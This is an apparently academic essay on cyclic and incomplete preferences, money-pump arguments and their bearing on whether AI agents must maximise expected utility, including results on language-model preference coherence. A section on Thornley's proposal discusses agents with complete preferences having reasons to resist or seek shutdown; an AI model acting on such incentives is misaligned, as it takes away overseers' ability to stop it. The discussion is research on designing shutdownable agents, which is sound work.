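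The second step in effect replaces R with its transitive closure, which adds a comparison between the ends of every chain of comparisons, so A, B and C tie. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Kotaro Suzumura proved in 1976 that a complete and transitive ranking can preserve all of an agent's weak and strict preferences only if no chain of weak preferences that includes a strict one returns to its starting point. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (2025) discusses this theorem.

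Nishimura and Ok acknowledge that other rules could replace the top cycle, and do not claim that theirs is the only right one. Their rule does guarantee a choice from every compact menu if both relations are continuous. It also excludes some behaviour. Suppose an agent is willing to choose x when only x and y are available. The agent cannot then choose only y from x, y and z:

- If x survives the first step, a chain leads from x to y and on to anything y can reach, so x is in the top cycle whenever y is.
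- If x does not survive, z must be obviously better than x. Since x is at least as good as y, z is also at least as good as y, and z is in the top cycle for the same reason.

The rule allows some behaviour that standard theory forbids. The majority agent may choose B from A, B and C, but never from A and B alone. This requires the agent to choose more than one option from some menus. Nishimura and Ok show that if the rule selects exactly one option from every finite menu, R must be transitive, and the agent chooses as standard theory predicts.

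### Inferring welfare from cyclic choices

The choice rule predicts what an agent may pick, but an adviser or policymaker may want to know which options are better for the agent. Nishimura considers someone who has a complete and transitive ranking but makes mistakes, so that the observed relation R contains cycles. The transitive core of R is an estimate of the true ranking. It places x at least as high as y exactly when, for every option z,

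- if z R x, then z R y; and
- if y R z, then x R z.

The transitive core is always transitive, but it may leave options unranked. Among A, B, C and A′, it ranks A above A′ and leaves every other pair unranked. It ranks A above A′ because C, the only option that beats A, also beats A′, and A also beats B, the only option that A′ beats. It does not rank A above B, because C beats A but loses to B.

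Nishimura derives this rule from six axioms and proves that no other rule satisfies them all. One axiom prevents the observer from inferring a preference that the agent's choices never revealed. Another requires that if the observer would rank x above y after looking at x, y and a third option, whichever option that is, the observer should still do so after looking at all the options. This axiom allows the observer to rank A above A′ even though the full set of choices contains a cycle from A to A′, B, C and back to A, because A and A′ are not part of a cycle with either B or C alone.

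The assumption that cycles are mistakes is less plausible for groups. If u, v and w represent three people, the majority cycle may reflect a real conflict between them, and there may be no true ranking to recover. Nishimura also applies the transitive core to majority voting, and in this example it keeps only the comparison that everyone agrees on.

*Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* compares the transitive core with a rule that ranks x above y only if the agent never chooses y when x is available. The two give the same answer for the majority agent if she follows the two-step choice rule. She never chooses A′ when A is available, but may choose any of A, B and C when all three are. Nishimura and Ok use the same test to recover an agent's obvious strict preferences from choices. This test requires observations from larger menus, whereas the transitive core can be found from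 pairwise choices alone.

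## Money pumps and whether AI agents must have complete, transitive preferences

AI safety researchers have often argued that sufficiently capable AI agents will act as expected-utility maximisers. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces this coherence argument to Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its first premise is that an agent who violates any of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms will accept some series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. Its second premise is that capable agents will not accept such trades, because developers and competition will weed out that kind of incompetence. The conclusion is that capable agents will satisfy the axioms and so act as if they maximised expected utility.

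The argument combines a claim about representation with a claim about losses. A representation theorem identifies which preferences a certain kind of function can describe, and involves no trades. A money pump is a series of trades, and whether it works depends on how the agent makes a sequence of choices. The Nishimura–Ok theorem concerns only representation. An agent can have utility functions without complete or transitive preferences, but having utility functions in this wider sense does not protect it from loss. The majority agent, for example, has three expected-utility functions and can still be money-pumped.

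Not all of the standard axioms are supported by money pumps. Someone who prefers two candy bars to one, but would not accept any risk of death for the second, violates continuity. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, shows that such a person will pay a fixed sum to remove an arbitrarily small risk, which may be unwise but is not a certain loss.

### Cycles

The majority agent strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose it has A, and a trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A′ for B, where A′ is A minus a small fee. The agent accepts each trade and ends up with A′, although all three of its selves prefer A to A′.

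The two-step choice rule does not prevent this. It never selects A′ from a menu that includes A, but it allows B, so the agent may set out to get B. Once the agent has B, A is no longer available, and the rule selects A′ over B.

Looking ahead does help. An agent that knows all the offers in advance can reason backwards from the last one. If it accepted B, it would go on to accept A′. It prefers C to A′, so it stops at C and pays nothing. Gustafsson therefore uses a different series, in which accepting any offer ends the trading. The agent again starts with A:

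1. Pay the fee and keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

The agent would accept the third offer, because it prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and it would take B. The first offer is then a choice between A′ and B, so the agent pays the fee for something it could have kept for free. Adding more offers at the start can raise the fee, and Gustafsson describes a version in which the agent pays over $1,000,000.

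This pump assumes that the agent considers only the options it can still reach. An agent that resolved to refuse every offer and kept to that plan would keep A. But it would have to refuse C at the last step while strictly preferring C to A, which Gustafsson considers irrational. The pump does not assume completeness, so an agent with a strict cycle cannot avoid it by leaving other options unranked.

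### Indifference that is not transitive

The threshold agent notices only differences above 1, and its strict preferences contain no cycle. If it starts with 1.2 and a trader offers to swap that for 0.6, and then 0.6 for 0, it is indifferent to each trade. It can end up with 0, although it strictly prefers 1.2. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing because the agent's preferences allow the trades but do not require them. An agent that trades only for something strictly better would keep 1.2.

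One way to force the agent's hand is to attach a small payment to each trade. If any payment breaks a tie, the ties become strict preferences and form a cycle. This fails against the threshold agent, who does not notice small payments. Gustafsson's other method uses gambles on three events, exactly one of which will happen:

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
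| G2 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| G3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |

G1 is strictly better than G2 in event 1 and ties with it in the other two. G2 compares with G3 in the same way, and so does G3 with G1. If the agent strictly prefers a gamble that is better in one event and no worse in the others, its strict preferences form a cycle, and the three-offer pump works. Each fee must be below 0.2 to preserve these comparisons, and the agent doesn't notice an amount that small. But extra offers at the start can raise the total fee above 1.

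The assumption about gambles is open to doubt. If the three events are equally likely, each gamble gives 0, 0.6 and 1.2 with probability 1/3 each, so all three gambles are the same lottery. An agent that cares only about the probabilities of outcomes, like those in Hara and colleagues' theory, must be indifferent between them. A threshold agent with a single coalition has no strict cycles even among lotteries, so this pump cannot work on it.

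### Unranked options

Ana prefers Lisbon with a free dinner to Lisbon without it, but cannot rank Norway against either. If she has booked Lisbon with the dinner, she might swap it for Norway, and then swap Norway for Lisbon without the dinner. She never accepts a trip she considers worse than the one she has, but she ends up with a worse trip than she started with.

This pump is also non-forcing. Gustafsson argues that Ana should refuse the first swap, since it might lead to something worse than her original booking and cannot lead to anything she prefers. He then turns this caution into a forcing pump. Ana starts again with her original booking, and accepting any offer ends the trading:

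1. Pay $5 and keep Lisbon.
2. Pay $10 and keep Lisbon.
3. Swap Lisbon for Norway.
4. Swap Lisbon for Norway and pay $5.

These sums are too small to make Ana prefer one trip to the other, so she might accept the fourth offer. She would accept the third, because refusing it risks paying $5 for a trip to Norway that she could have had for nothing, with no chance of getting anything she prefers to it. The second offer is then a choice between Norway and paying $10 to keep Lisbon, and she might choose either. If she refuses the first offer, she risks paying $10 instead of $5, again with no chance of anything she prefers. So she accepts it and pays $5 for a trip she already had.

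The same pump works against some agents with complete preferences, because indifference can behave like a gap in preference. For example, someone may be indifferent between trips to Austin and Boston, and remain indifferent if the Boston trip costs a dollar more, while still preferring the cheaper Boston trip to the more expensive one.

The pump again assumes that Ana ignores the options she has turned down. Suppose she instead follows the rule of never choosing something worse than an option she has already turned down. If she turned down Norway when it was free, she cannot then pay $5 for it, and if she refused to pay $5 to keep Lisbon, she cannot then pay $10. Refusing is no longer risky, and she can keep Lisbon for nothing.

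The rule does not make Ana act against her preferences, provided her strict preferences are transitive and she knows which offers are coming. If the rule forbids an option because she turned down something better, it also forbids anything worse than that option. It could leave her with no permitted option only if everything remaining were worse than something she had turned down, and she can avoid that by looking ahead. The majority agent, by contrast, can keep A only by refusing something it strictly prefers.

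Gustafsson considers a similar policy of following a plan unless you prefer to abandon it. He accepts that this policy would block the pump if rationality required it, but he denies that rationality does. In his view, the free trip to Norway is gone by the time Ana reaches the fourth offer, so there is no reason for it to affect her choice. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, replies that what matters for designing AI agents is whether developers can train an agent to make a plan and stick to it, and that it hardly matters whether rationality requires this. Thornley's seems the better standard for the coherence argument, because that argument predicts what capable agents will do. An agent that avoids losses by remembering its earlier choices is under no pressure from those losses to change its preferences.

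Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity and for the standard independence axiom both assume completeness, so they fail if the money-pump argument for completeness fails. His arguments against strict cycles and for a weaker form of independence do not depend on completeness.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves a more general result for agents whose preferences satisfy Suzumura's condition, which rules out cycles containing a strict preference. Petersen's agent chooses among the plans it currently finds acceptable, excluding any that was previously strictly worse than another of them. It never ends up following a plan strictly worse than another it could have followed. The result extends to uncertainty and does not require the agent's preferences to be complete or even transitive.

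But Petersen's result does not cover the majority agent or the threshold agent, whose preferences are complete but not transitive. Any complete relation that satisfies Suzumura's condition is transitive, so these results are a much better defense of incomplete preferences than of intransitive preferences among options the agent can rank.

### A use for incomplete preferences

Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to stop AI agents from resisting shutdown. If an agent has complete preferences and is indifferent between an early and a late shutdown, a slight improvement to either will make it prefer that one, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown or to seek it. An agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference between the two without being indifferent, and it may still have no preference after a slight improvement to either.

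Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between "trajectories" (possible courses of the agent's operation up to shutdown) of the same length. For example, an agent might prefer more money in its user's bank account to less when shutdown comes at the same time, but it would have no preference between $100 with an early shutdown and $1 million with a late one. Given some further conditions, Thornley proves that such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different shutdown times. It will not give anything up to change those probabilities. Thornley and coauthors have tested the training method on simple agents, giving them less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length.

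These preferences are incomplete but transitive, so representing them does not require the full maxmin form. Suppose a bounded function u ranks trajectories of the same length. Then two functions are enough for a multi-utility representation: u plus a large bonus for each unit of length, and u minus the same bonus. Both rank trajectories of equal length as u does, but they rank trajectories of different lengths in opposite orders, which makes those trajectories incomparable.

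In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that rational agents need not maximise expected utility, and that developers could build tool-like systems whose preferences are locally coherent but have no single utility function.

### Would agents complete their own preferences?

Thornley's proposal fails if agents tend to fill the gaps in their preferences. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that they will, using two people who share a pizza. John and David value three toppings as follows:

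| Person | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John and David receive random offers to change their pizza, and accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

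Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract under which John gives up his veto with one probability and David gives up his with another. They choose the two probabilities so that the overall chance of anchovy stays the same. Pepperoni becomes more likely and mushroom less likely, which both John and David want. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a single agent with this kind of incomplete preference has the same incentive to complete it.

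They acknowledge that John and David plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If the two also planned ahead when trading, they could get the same benefit without the contract. They would accept anchovy now, knowing that they could exchange it for pepperoni later. In practice an agent may not know which offers are coming, but it can estimate their probabilities and use them to compare plans. The argument is stronger when a developer or a training process chooses the preferences in advance for an agent that will not plan ahead.

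A different worry is that the agent's past choices will gradually settle its preferences. If it must never choose anything worse than what it has turned down, each refusal may rule out later options. Petersen calls this trammelling and argues that it is harmless when the agent knows what choices it may face. A mule that cannot rank hay against water may arbitrarily start walking towards the hay. We can then predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have chosen the water.

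Petersen proves that some gaps always remain when the agent does not know what choices it may face. If no new options appear, none of the gaps close. But this gives the agent no reason to protect its gaps. If it changed its preferences so that it always chose hay over water, it would never do anything that its present preferences rank as worse. Someone who wants to preserve a gap may therefore have to train the agent to preserve it.

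### How much exploitation matters

Bales doubts that capable agents will avoid every money pump, even if the pumps work in theory. To exploit an agent, someone has to know its preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the right things to trade. That person could often use fraud, threats or better information instead, and these also work against expected-utility maximisers.

Avoiding all money pumps also has drawbacks. Checking every preference for consistency takes computing power and training effort that could improve the agent in other ways. An agent with cyclic preferences might also not want to build a successor without them. If the original agent prefers C to A but the successor prefers A to C, the successor may pay to replace C with an option the original considers worse.

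Company boards often decide by majority vote, so a board of three can have the same cyclic preferences as the majority agent. Boards still vote this way in competitive markets, which suggests that the losses are small or outweighed by the benefits of voting. Bales concludes that the pressure to avoid exploitation will probably bring AI agents closer to expected-utility maximisation, especially in situations they meet often, but not all the way.

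Bales adds that even a perfect expected-utility maximiser could be hard to predict, because we can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility if we choose the probabilities and utilities freely.

### Tests on language models

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) proposes testing language models with representation theorems that rule out some behaviour. One test gives a model a budget and a list of prices, asks what it would buy, and repeats the question with different prices. Sydney Afriat proved that some sensible utility function explains all the purchases exactly when they satisfy a consistency condition. Researchers can check this condition without deciding what the model should buy. The maxmin theorem could not provide such a test for pairwise choices, since any set of answers would pass.

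Andrews reviews earlier tests of models, whose results vary with the task, but runs no new ones. Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 budgeting tasks and found average consistency scores above 0.997 out of 1. These scores were higher than people's in similar experiments, but each task involved only two goods and few budgets, which leaves less room for inconsistency. Tak and colleagues (2026) tested the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms directly and found widespread violations, though fewer when models did more reasoning.

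Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of statements describing possible outcomes, and concluded that larger models have more coherent preferences. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this conclusion more strictly. They turned each of 100 of the statements into a series of seven versions, ordered from least to most desirable. They then paired each version with 30 other statements, with 20 forced choices per pair. A model that prefers a statement to an alternative should also prefer an improved version of that statement, so it should choose more desirable versions over the same alternative at least as often as less desirable ones.

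On average across 16 model configurations, the win rates never fell in 59.5% of cases. This figure ranged from 10.1% for the base version of GLM-4.5, which was only pretrained, to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. But when the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they chose the more desirable one 97.3% of the time. So they mostly recognised which version was better, but did not apply that ranking consistently when comparing each version with something else.

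Size did not reliably help. Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

But it did not help every model. GLM-4.5 Hybrid fell from 79.5% to 70.7% with reasoning.

A single small dip anywhere in the seven win rates counted as a failure, and most of the curves rose overall. A dip from 50% to 48% is also weak evidence of a strict preference in either direction. These figures therefore do not mean that about 40% of the models' preferences were cyclic, but they do count against the claim that these models already behave like expected-utility maximisers.

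The tests are less informative about completeness, because a model forced to choose will pick an option even where its preferences have a gap. Repeated choices can be more informative if we follow Thornley and treat random choice as a lack of preference. Researchers could then apply the free-dinner test, which checks whether a model still chooses randomly between two options after one of them improves. But that test distinguishes gaps from ties only if the model's preferences are transitive, so pairwise choices alone cannot establish that its preferences are incomplete.
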